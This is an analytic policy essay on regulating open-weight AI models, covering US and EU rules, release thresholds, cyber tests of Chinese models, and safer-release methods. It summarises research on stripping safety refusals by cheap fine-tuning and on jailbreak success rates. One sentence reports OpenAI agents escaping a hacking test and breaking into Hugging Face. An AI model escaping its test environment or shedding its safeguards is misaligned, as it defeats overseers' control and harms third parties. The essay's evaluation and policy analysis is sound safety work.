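| Liability for hosts | American companies that sell access | Foreign hosts and private use | Considered, not adopted |
| Supply-chain ban | American hosts and cloud companies | Foreign hosts and private copies | Considered, not adopted |
| Procurement bans | Federal agencies and their suppliers | The rest of the market | Bills pending |
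| Disclosure rule | Companies that know which models they use | Products with a hidden Chinese base model | Under consideration |

The Entity List bars American firms from supplying a listed company without a licence, but not from downloading what that company publishes. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 and has continued to publish. The American coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have both built in its models, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official. A listing would probably hurt Moonshot more, because its model licence requires large hosts to sign an agreement with it, and many companies' lawyers would advise against signing one with a listed firm.

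Sanctions that banned payments would make that agreement almost impossible, but they wouldn't affect companies that run the weights themselves without paying the developer, as Airbnb and DoorDash do. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog's summary of a congressional investigation. Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, and an assistant that uses them handles about 80,000 customer exchanges a day.

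The technology industry opposed restrictions almost unanimously. On 22 July the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies signed a letter warning that a ban on Chinese models would raise American start-ups' costs. Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and, by Lawfare's count, more than 230 others signed a second letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories argued that open weights strengthen competition, prevent lock-in to one supplier and give defenders tools as capable as the attackers'. They conceded that modified versions of released models are "difficult to trace or reverse", but opposed prohibition. They asked the government to provide computing power for start-ups and researchers and to avoid premature restrictions.

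Google and OpenAI signed the letter, although both keep their best models closed. Anthropic did not sign, and wanted the government to restrict chips and industrial-scale distillation instead. In a statement, it argued that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, so cutting them off is the most direct remedy. Many signatories had money at stake because they sell chips or hosting, or build products on cheap models, so their support is poor evidence that open weights are safe. The letter is still good evidence that a ban would be politically difficult. MacCarthy thinks industry lobbying is partly why the government left open models out of its testing programme.

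Concern about relations with Beijing also discouraged the administration from imposing restrictions. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with China. As of mid-October, no one had been listed over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). In November, around the time President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the administration was considering a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models. The rule was appealing because it might discourage use without new restrictions that could anger the industry or Beijing, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI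 to counter China models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

By early December, it was still legal in the United States to download and use Chinese weights and to sell access to them. Washington's firmest measure, a November rule on renting chips abroad, concerned computing power rather than weights. The rule could delay Z.ai's next flagship model until 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

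Congress has been more active, mostly on government purchasing. The proposed China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using or buying Chinese models and from buying software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill names ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba, and would keep their models out of the Defense Department. It also covers any model substantially derived from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation or merging. Zhou expects such rules to discourage use well beyond the government, because a software company with one federal customer may not want to maintain two versions of its product. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

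Another bill takes a softer approach by promoting American open models and publicising the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). If it works, American companies will have more reason to publish open models.

### Ban, test or leave alone

The case for acting early rests largely on the history of Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecoms equipment makers. A congressional committee warned about them in 2012, but American phone companies kept buying their products because they were cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee argue in a November report that AI models will be harder to remove, because a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products". Cursor's maker,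 Anysphere, built its flagship model on a Moonshot model, and the public learned of this only when an independent developer worked it out.

The committees' own evidence weakens the comparison. DoorDash told them it had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. It said that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately. This is very different from removing radio equipment from thousands of masts. A company that keeps track of the models it uses can wait for evidence of harm before it switches, so waiting looks less risky than the committees suggest. The comparison holds better for companies that don't know which models their suppliers' products are built on.

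This may be why the two committees don't ask for a general ban. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, their 12 recommendations include a standard for recording where a model came from and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a broader proposal to prohibit all imports of Chinese AI technology, but it did not become law.

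The former State Department official writing in Just Security wants the government to test models before restricting them. The official argues that a ban can't recall files that have already been released, and that without published evidence it would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. The Commerce Department would set standards for hidden backdoors, resistance to hijacking and political bias, and about $60 million a year would pay for regular testing. The department could then use the results to justify restrictions under its power over technology supply chains. The government could name particular companies, as it did when it banned the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky in 2024, or define a whole category, as it did for Chinese connected cars in 2025. The official expects that no current Chinese model would come close to passing, so the proposal is closer to a ban than it first appears.

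The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Running the model on American hardware does not remove this risk, and a user would be unlikely to notice the problem without systematic testing.

MacCarthy would make safety tests a condition of selling any model in the United States, whether open or closed, American or foreign. He rejects the argument that a ban on models that fail the tests is unenforceable. Most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud, and American law can reach both. He compares the objection to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, though many countries have banned guns successfully.

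The comparison works for ordinary companies, which would stop using an outlawed model. It works less well for attackers, because one leaked copy of a model can supply everyone, while a smuggler has to move every gun separately. MacCarthy acknowledges that offshore facilities are the real gap and thinks cooperation with China could close it.

Opponents of restricting open weights want the law to punish harmful conduct instead. JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, asks how a ban would apply to an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, a version improved by an American start-up, or a derivative hosted in Europe. He would prosecute fraud and theft of trade secrets, limit certain companies' access to chips, and let the government decline to buy models it distrusts. He is a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in AI, but his questions are good,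 and Section 1651 shows how broadly a ban could apply. The weakness of his approach is that prosecution does little about an attacker in a country that won't cooperate.

The Commerce Department's supply-chain power also faces a legal obstacle, because it rests on an emergency law that exempts "informational materials". In 2020 federal courts blocked restrictions on the Chinese app TikTok partly because of that exemption, and a developer or user could argue that it covers model weights. Congress can avoid the problem by passing a new law, as it did with TikTok. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025, but relied heavily on the danger that TikTok would collect Americans' data for China. Running weights on an American server sends no data to China, so the government would need a different justification.

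An American ban on use might not make Chinese labs publish less. It would lower R_o in the publishing condition, because Moonshot would lose its revenue from American hosts. But R_c, the value of keeping the model exclusive, would hardly rise, because American companies that can't use a free Chinese model probably couldn't use a closed one either. Labs would still gain users in other countries by publishing.

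### Europe

The EU's AI Act is the only major Western law that directly regulates the release of general-purpose models, and it partly exempts open-source ones. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but providers of open-source models don't have to prepare the technical documentation that closed providers must give regulators and customers.

Not all open-weight models qualify for this exemption. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence doesn't count as open source if it forbids commercial use or requires large users to get a separate agreement. DeepSeek's MIT licence qualifies, but Moonshot's licence for K3 and MiniMax's for M2.7 appear not to, because they include such terms to protect the companies' revenue.

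The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider can contest this, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro is 3% below it, well within the estimate's margin of error. Kimi K3.1 Pro would cross it after about 16 trillion tokens of training, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024. China's proposed threshold would allow ten times as many. Most open models near the frontier are therefore probably over the EU threshold or will be soon.

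Providers of systemic-risk models have further duties, several of which change once the weights are public.

| Duty | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model, including against attacks | Possible | Possible for the original, but not for every modified version |
| Reduce systemic risks | Possible through training, data and filters | Impossible to filter requests or close accounts on other people's machines |
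| Report serious incidents | Possible | Possible only for incidents the provider hears about |
| Protect the weights from theft | Possible | Pointless |
| Withdraw or recall the model if the Commission requires it | Possible | Possible to stop distributing it, but not to recover copies |

The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers takes some account of this, for example by ending the security duty once the weights are public. It also tells providers to consider how they will release a model when choosing safeguards, and to pick ones that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. This could amount to a ban on open release for some models, because a developer that can keep the risk acceptable only by monitoring users can't publish the weights and still meet its duties. The Act doesn't prohibit publishing a large model that is acceptably safe without such monitoring.

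*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, warned that existing governance frameworks were not equipped for models that nobody can recall and whose safeguards users can bypass. The AI Act addresses this problem by focusing almost entirely on the decision to release. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is a real threat to Mistral, Meta or Amazon. The Act also applies to Chinese labs that offer models in the EU, even free of charge, but a fine would be hard to collect from a company with few assets there.

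A foreign lab can also exclude Europe in its licence. Meta did this with the versions of Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 that could process images, which companies based in the EU had no right to use. Under the guidelines, a European firm that builds an excluded model into its own product takes on the provider's duties itself. Such exclusions therefore discourage use in Europe without affecting publication elsewhere. A European company that fine-tunes a model, however, becomes its provider only if it uses more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original.

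European governments have also acted against Chinese AI services, but not against weights. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek's app blocked in January 2025 because of how the company handled personal data. The order didn't apply to Italians who ran DeepSeek's published models on their own machines, so stricter data rules give companies another reason to use open weights. According to the Atlantic Council, the European Commission's recent cybersecurity plan recommends open-source models where appropriate. Mistral's business also depends partly on publishing its models. The EU is therefore unlikely to want a general ban, even if its rules for the largest models become stricter.

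### International agreements

Neither of the recent international initiatives restricts the release of weights. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's report, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk. A developer could keep every promise in it and still release open weights. The United States, China, Meta and Google didn't sign.

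Britain's proposed Manchester Compact could matter more, because it would go to the G20, which includes both the United States and China. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced the plan on 30 November and wants it to cover human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these topics rules out open weights, but Burnham's central principle, that humans must always keep control of AI, might. If "control" means that someone must be able to switch a model off, no open model can comply, but if it means that the people running a model must supervise it, an open model can comply as easily as a closed one. Governments that disagree about open weights could therefore all sign the principle and interpret it differently.

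Without a wider agreement, a ban in one country would mostly change who publishes open weights. If the United States stopped Amazon and Meta from releasing them, companies that wanted open models would download Kimi or DeepSeek instead. A second Just Security article argues that ending American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China, but would shift the spread of open AI towards Chinese models. Most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to train a frontier model, so they will build on whichever good one is free. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for the others to restrict releases first. American officials don't want Chinese models to take the place of American ones, and Chinese officials would give up influence abroad if they stopped first.

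The shift wouldn't be complete, because few countries have labs that can publish near the frontier. If Moonshot fell behind or stopped publishing, an American ban would keep Amazon, the strongest alternative, from filling the gap. Together, the United States and China could stop nearly every company now publishing near the frontier, with Mistral the main exception. MacCarthy hoped that the two governments' AI safety talks, planned for September, would lead to joint controls on dangerous models. He also thought the United States had weakened its position by exempting open models from its tests, since China could then sell to Americans without agreeing to anything.

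## How dangerous must a model be before its weights are withheld?

Neither the US nor the EU has set a level of danger at which a company must withhold a model's weights, so each developer sets its own limit. The kind of limit matters as much as the level. If developers withhold every model above a fixed level of hacking or biological ability, open release near the frontier will end once ordinary progress takes frontier models past that level, even if the commercial reasons to publish remain strong. A limit based on what attackers can already get would rise with the frontier and might never prevent a release.

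### Why the same ability is riskier in published weights

The developer of a closed model can monitor requests, close accounts, withdraw the model and improve its filters after an attack gets through. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that a developer loses these options permanently once it publishes the weights.

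The only safeguard that stays with released weights is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, wrote in its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that users who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if the model resists hostile prompts well.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of the next model, GLM-5.3. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, adds from the same report that Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to produce a version that refused only 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and answered science questions as well as before. Other people had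 put modified versions online within days of the release.

Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning a model for harmless purposes damaged its safety training, and standard tests often missed the damage.

A company deciding whether to release a model's weights has to judge how the model would behave without safeguards. The main obstacle left for an attacker is hardware. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre machines, but anyone can rent them.

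### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that publishing a model adds beyond the harm people could already do with other tools and models. It depends on circumstances outside the model as well as on the model itself.

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a model can turn a known flaw in a web browser into a working attack. If its developer published the weights, 450 criminal groups could use the model, and each would attack 1,000 computers. The attacks would work only on computers whose owners hadn't installed the fix.

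| Situation at the time of release | Groups already able to attack | Groups able after release | Computers without the fix | Break-ins added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No similar model exists | 50 | 450 | 40% | 160,000 |
| A similar closed model exists, and some attackers get past its filters | 150 | 450 | 40% | 120,000 |
| The same, but people install fixes faster | 150 | 450 | 10% | 30,000 |
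| Another developer has already published an equal model | 450 | 450 | 10% | 0 |

The model is identical in every row. In the second row, the closed model lowers the marginal risk only because its filters let some attackers through. If they stopped every attacker, 50 groups could still attack after the release, and the release would add as much harm as in the first row. A company that defends a release by pointing to an equally capable closed model must therefore show that attackers can use the closed one.

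In the last row the release adds nothing, but 45,000 break-ins still happen (450 × 1,000 × 10%). The main weakness of marginal risk as a standard for release is that it ignores harm that would happen anyway. If each new open model adds 10% to the harm and everyone accepts 10% as small, five releases raise the harm by 61%.

The comparison should also include tools other than AI. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), researchers without such a model can already find many of the flaws that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finds. That lowers the marginal risk from expert attackers, but it may not lower the risk from people without those researchers' skills, whom a published model would help most.

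Defences also take longer to deploy in some fields than in others. A software company can write a fix in days and send it to millions of computers, while a vaccine against a new virus takes months to develop and distribute. The same test should therefore rule out open release at a lower level of ability in biology than in hacking, unless other defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, improve.

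### The limits companies set for themselves

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework calls a model's capability "high" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm. The framework requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before releasing such a model. For a closed model, these can include filters and account bans. Before releasing the open model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI had to ask whether an attacker could later train it to the "high" level.

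*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss. The company trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in hacking and in biology, giving the biology copies access to a web browser. The copies still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below "high" in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss raised biological ability slightly at most. After these tests, OpenAI decided that it could publish the weights.

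This is a much better test than asking the finished model dangerous questions and counting the refusals. But it covered only what OpenAI's researchers could achieve with mid-2025 methods and tools, while attackers can keep improving a published model for years.

*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, objects that OpenAI measured danger against a shifting baseline, under its own rules and without outside oversight. Outside experts did review OpenAI's method, but OpenAI made the release decision itself. The article also notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests. OpenAI's caution therefore had little effect on what attackers could download.

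Several companies' rules take rival models into account. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards, provided that OpenAI first confirms the change in risk and announces it. Meta's framework of February 2025 reserved its most serious category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which a model can't do if an equally capable one is already available. Moonshot aims not to advance the frontier of hacking ability, a standard that also depends on what other models can do.

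A threshold can still delay a release, as when Meta withheld Muse Spark's weights in April 2026 over biological and chemical risks. But none of these rules commits a company to permanently withholding the weights of models with a given level of ability.

### What tests of open models have found

Hacking is the field with the best public measurements. In July 2026 AISI compared two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. In the first part of the comparison, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, grouped into four levels of difficulty from technical beginner to expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as the best closed models released four months before it. V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

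The second part used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model for hacking even when it came out.

AISI therefore put the best open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It trusted the network result less because it had fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model may get stuck on a network when it plans badly, even if it hacks well. AISI also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

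Low prices add to the concern. One long run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run, although the extra runs help only if V4-Pro sometimes succeeds.

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. Their assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found K3 well behind the leading closed models but ahead of GLM-5.2. It used ExploitBench, a test with 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The best closed models, with their safeguards switched off, reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

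On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one run out of ten. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show whether K3 could attack well-protected networks. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

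GLM-5.3 was a larger step. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic gave it 410 attempts on ExploitBench, ten for each flaw. It produced a complete attack in 50, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could be chance. On 100 tasks from other open-source programs, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4 and Mythos Preview in 6, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

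Anthropic's researchers also had GLM-5.3 spend a day looking for flaws in a popular browser, with less than an hour of their own attention. Vonk reports that the model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This is more troubling than the test scores, because no fix exists for a flaw that nobody knows about.

The security firm Irregular reached a similar view of the model's rank, though not of its level. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of the firm's 13 attack scenarios at least once and refused none. That was Irregular's strongest result for an open model. In a separate test, the model had to find flaws that Irregular had planted in open-source code. It used code memorised in training in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed.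 Some of its apparent skill at finding flaws may therefore come from memorisation, although Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites Kimi K3's failure to produce a complete attack as a sign that people may be more alarmed about open models than the threat warrants. That was a reasonable reading in July, but by the end of August anyone could download a model that produced a complete attack in about an eighth of its attempts. A reassuring test result for one open model can therefore go out of date within weeks.

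### Does an open equal follow every restricted model?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. It gave access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software first. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* confirmed that the model was a step up from earlier ones.

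Open models trail closed ones by some months, so an open model with the same dangerous ability should appear some months after the closed one. Unless somebody stops its publication, the ability will then become available to everyone. This prediction depends on open developers keeping pace in that particular ability and on at least one of them being willing to publish.

In April, Nathan Lambert examined the first assumption in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in his newsletter, Interconnects. He argued that open models had kept up better on well-known benchmarks than on varied agentic tasks, so general rankings could not establish when an open equivalent of Mythos would arrive. He still found the concern about Mythos harder to dismiss than the earlier alarm over GPT-4, which had involved more hypothetical risks. In July, AISI also cautioned that its estimate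 of four to seven months did not predict whether open models would reproduce Mythos Preview's jump.

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, 143 days (under five months) after the announcement of Mythos Preview. That release made the prediction true for building attacks from known flaws. This was quick, because Epoch AI had judged in June that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in that skill.

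The evidence on hacking as a whole is mixed. In its own assessment, published on 17 September, CAISI placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models, which fits the Mythos comparison. Barry put it level with the best closed models of six to seven months before August, which means January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Irregular first saw similar progress in GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. GLM-5.3 is therefore better described as equal to Mythos at one dangerous skill than in general.

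Frontier models had also improved. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, while the best American model scored 100%. On a related test, the scores were 9.4% and 44.4%. CAISI's scores are much higher than Anthropic's because CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave credit for partial success.

Anthropic had meanwhile loosened its own restriction. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. So in June Anthropic considered only unfiltered access to this ability too dangerous, and Z.ai's release provided that access.

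Z.ai waited two weeks before the release, and no government prevented it. So, at least for a Chinese developer in August 2026, the level of hacking ability that would prevent an open release was higher than the level that led Anthropic to restrict a model in April, though we can't tell from one case how much higher.

### The case for publishing anyway

Defenders need capable models as well, and closed ones sometimes refuse to help them, which is why Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in Linux. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argues that small security teams and volunteer maintainers of open-source software should also have advanced tools and not depend on a few closed companies.

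Defenders do benefit from capable models, but they don't always need published weights. Project Glasswing's members used a closed model to find more than 10,000 flaws. Anthropic chose the members, though, and a small hospital or a volunteer programmer was unlikely to be among them. Once everyone has the same model, attackers have an advantage because they need only one unfixed flaw, while a defender has to fix them all. But defenders can search their own code before releasing it, which gives them a head start. Nobody has yet measured which side gains more from an open model as good as GLM-5.3.

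Researchers benefit more clearly. The AISI team that studies how models work needs access to weights for some of its research, and anyone who has downloaded a model can repeat an experiment years later without worrying that the developer has changed the model.

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, cited in a Newsroom America report (2026) on the dispute over GLM-5.3, considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that the restrictions that followed Mythos could concentrate control in a few companies and US agencies, and draw money and attention away from repairing the weak systems that make attacks so damaging.

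This argument is a strong reason not to close all capable models, but a weaker reason to release one that has a particular hacking skill, since a model can spread economic and political power widely without being able to break into browsers. A critic can answer that somebody still has to decide which skills to leave out and who counts as a legitimate defender, and that these decisions would probably fall to the same few companies and agencies.

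Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would also gain customers if open models disappeared. Lawfare cites an Axios source, described as close to the Trump administration, who claims that leading AI labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open weights every three to five months. Vonk observes that Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3 concerns a cheap competitor, and that Anthropic ends it by asking governments to test that model's successors. Jensen Huang wants more open American models, and his company, Nvidia, sells the chips they need. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) complains that such interests on all sides have kept the debate shallow.

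Because Anthropic has an interest in the matter, it is useful that CAISI, which doesn't share that interest, checked its claim. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking so far, which supports Anthropic's main point. But CAISI also showed that the best American models were well ahead, so the release looks less like giving away the most advanced capabilities.

### How much harm has there been?

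There is little public evidence of serious harm from open weights. *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026) reports Lambert's observation that by 6 October, 39 days after GLM-5.3 became available, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert considers this a point against banning open models. A year earlier, Özcan and colleagues also found no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but they refused to treat its absence as evidence of safety.

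The closest case to proven harm from published weights is an attack on Taiwan's government. Axios reported in August that researchers at the security company Dream found that the attackers had used open-source AI agents. An agent is the software that lets a model carry out a series of actions, and an open-source agent can run on a closed model, so the attack may not have involved published weights.

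Investigators have documented much more misuse of closed models than of open-weight ones. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biology. The break-in at Hugging Face involved OpenAI's own agents, which had escaped from a hacking test.

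These cases show that keeping weights secret doesn't prevent misuse, but not that closed models are misused more than open ones. Misuse of closed models is easier to detect because Anthropic can see what its users ask for, while nobody sees the requests sent to a private copy of GLM-5.3. Investigators would have to recognise that model from traces on a victim's machines.

Thirty-nine days without a publicly attributed attack prove little. If criminals carried out one serious attack with GLM-5.3 every two months, and investigators identified the model in one case out of five, the expected number of attributed attacks in that time would be roughly 0.13, so there would be an 88% chance of seeing none. A year without one would be much stronger evidence, because at the same attack and detection rates the chance of that would be about 30%, and it would fall quickly if attacks were more frequent.

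The record so far is evidence against the most alarming forecasts. If GLM-5.3 had let thousands of unskilled people carry out major attacks, somebody would probably have noticed within weeks.

### Could developers publish more safely?

The most promising method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing documents about dangerous biology from the training data. The filtering added less than 1% to the training compute. The models did much worse on questions about biological threats but no worse on unrelated subjects.

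The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material. The protection held through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. But the models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example as a search result. Filtering therefore protects less when the information is available elsewhere and the user knows what to look for.

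Other attempts have had smaller effects. In 2025, Anthropic filtered material about weapons of mass destruction from a test model's training data, which reduced the model's margin over random guessing on questions about such weapons by a third. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, its published DNA model. Other researchers later restored part of the missing ability.

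Filtering training data looks less useful against hacking than against biological weapons. Facts about a particular pathogen appear in relatively few documents, whereas breaking into software draws on the same skills as writing and repairing it. When Moonshot filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, the model's score on the company's hacking test fell by less than ten points. A developer that filtered much more would probably make its model worse at programming, which many customers pay for. No published test of filtering on a model near the frontier shows whether strong reasoning can make up for the missing knowledge.

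Tamper-resistant training leaves the knowledge in the model and tries to make the safeguards hard to remove. The developer simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported that its safeguards survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) then found that minor changes to the attack often defeated such methods. Özcan and colleagues also mention the complaint that these methods weaken useful abilities, but think it is too early to give up on them. Developers can't rely on these methods yet, because the safeguards must withstand every later attack and released copies can't be repaired.

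Developers can also stage access, giving a model to trusted users before everyone else. Özcan and colleagues want stricter stages for models that testing shows to be more dangerous, so that the most capable models might reach only verified users with approved purposes. Z.ai briefly staged access to GLM-5.3, letting selected security partners use it in controlled environments before releasing the weights. Project Glasswing is the best evidence that giving trusted users a head start can be useful, though it involved a closed model.

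Staged release works only while the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, as the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model showed. Permanently limiting a model's downloads to verified users would also end its open-weight release.

The remaining option is for open developers to delay releasing their weights. AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same ability. A delay could lengthen that time, but it wouldn't protect people who never install fixes, and they are the most likely victims of a model that exploits known flaws. Z.ai's two-week delay was long enough to finish some tests but not to fix much of the world's software.

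A longer wait would soon make it hard to stay near the frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when Moonshot published it, and Moonshot's last two flagships came out 100 days apart. If Moonshot kept to that interval and nobody else published a better model, the lag would reach 164 days just before each new release. Waiting an extra 90 days to publish each flagship would raise that peak to 254 days, more than eight months. Moonshot could add only about 19 days before the peak passed six months.

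If only one developer delays its release, the delay may also fail to prevent misuse. If Moonshot holds back a model for three months and Z.ai releases an equally capable one in the meantime, attackers get the same capabilities anyway, and Z.ai gets the users.

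## Who would publish weights if the leading companies stopped?

If Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba, MiniMax, Amazon and Meta all stopped publishing new flagships, the models already online would stay within six months of the frontier only until early March 2027, because closed models reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level around 1 September 2026. For open models to stay within six months after that, someone else would have to publish a model better than Kimi.

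If only the Chinese labs stopped, Amazon would be the obvious replacement, but its Ergo model is weaker than Kimi and was 177 days behind the frontier at launch. Without Amazon and Meta, the main candidates are Nvidia, a few American start-ups, Mistral, and non-profit and public projects.

### Nvidia

Nvidia has more money and easier access to chips than any other candidate, and it sells more chips when models are free. It publishes the Nemotron family of language models, along with training data and recipes. According to *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026), in October 2026 it added models for vision, document search, business data, robotics and biology, and offered them to European companies as a way to run AI on infrastructure they control.

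Jensen Huang, who had led Nvidia since 1993 and argued for open American models, resigned on 12 November. The finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive while the board looked for a successor (Cameron, 2026, *Who could replace Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO?*). The open-model policy has held so far. Within days Nvidia released an open chemistry dataset and training recipes for scientists, and on 1 December it announced a new open model family, Nemotron 4. Staff had probably planned both before Huang left, so neither is strong evidence of what a permanent successor will do. But Nvidia has an interest in selling chips whoever runs the company.

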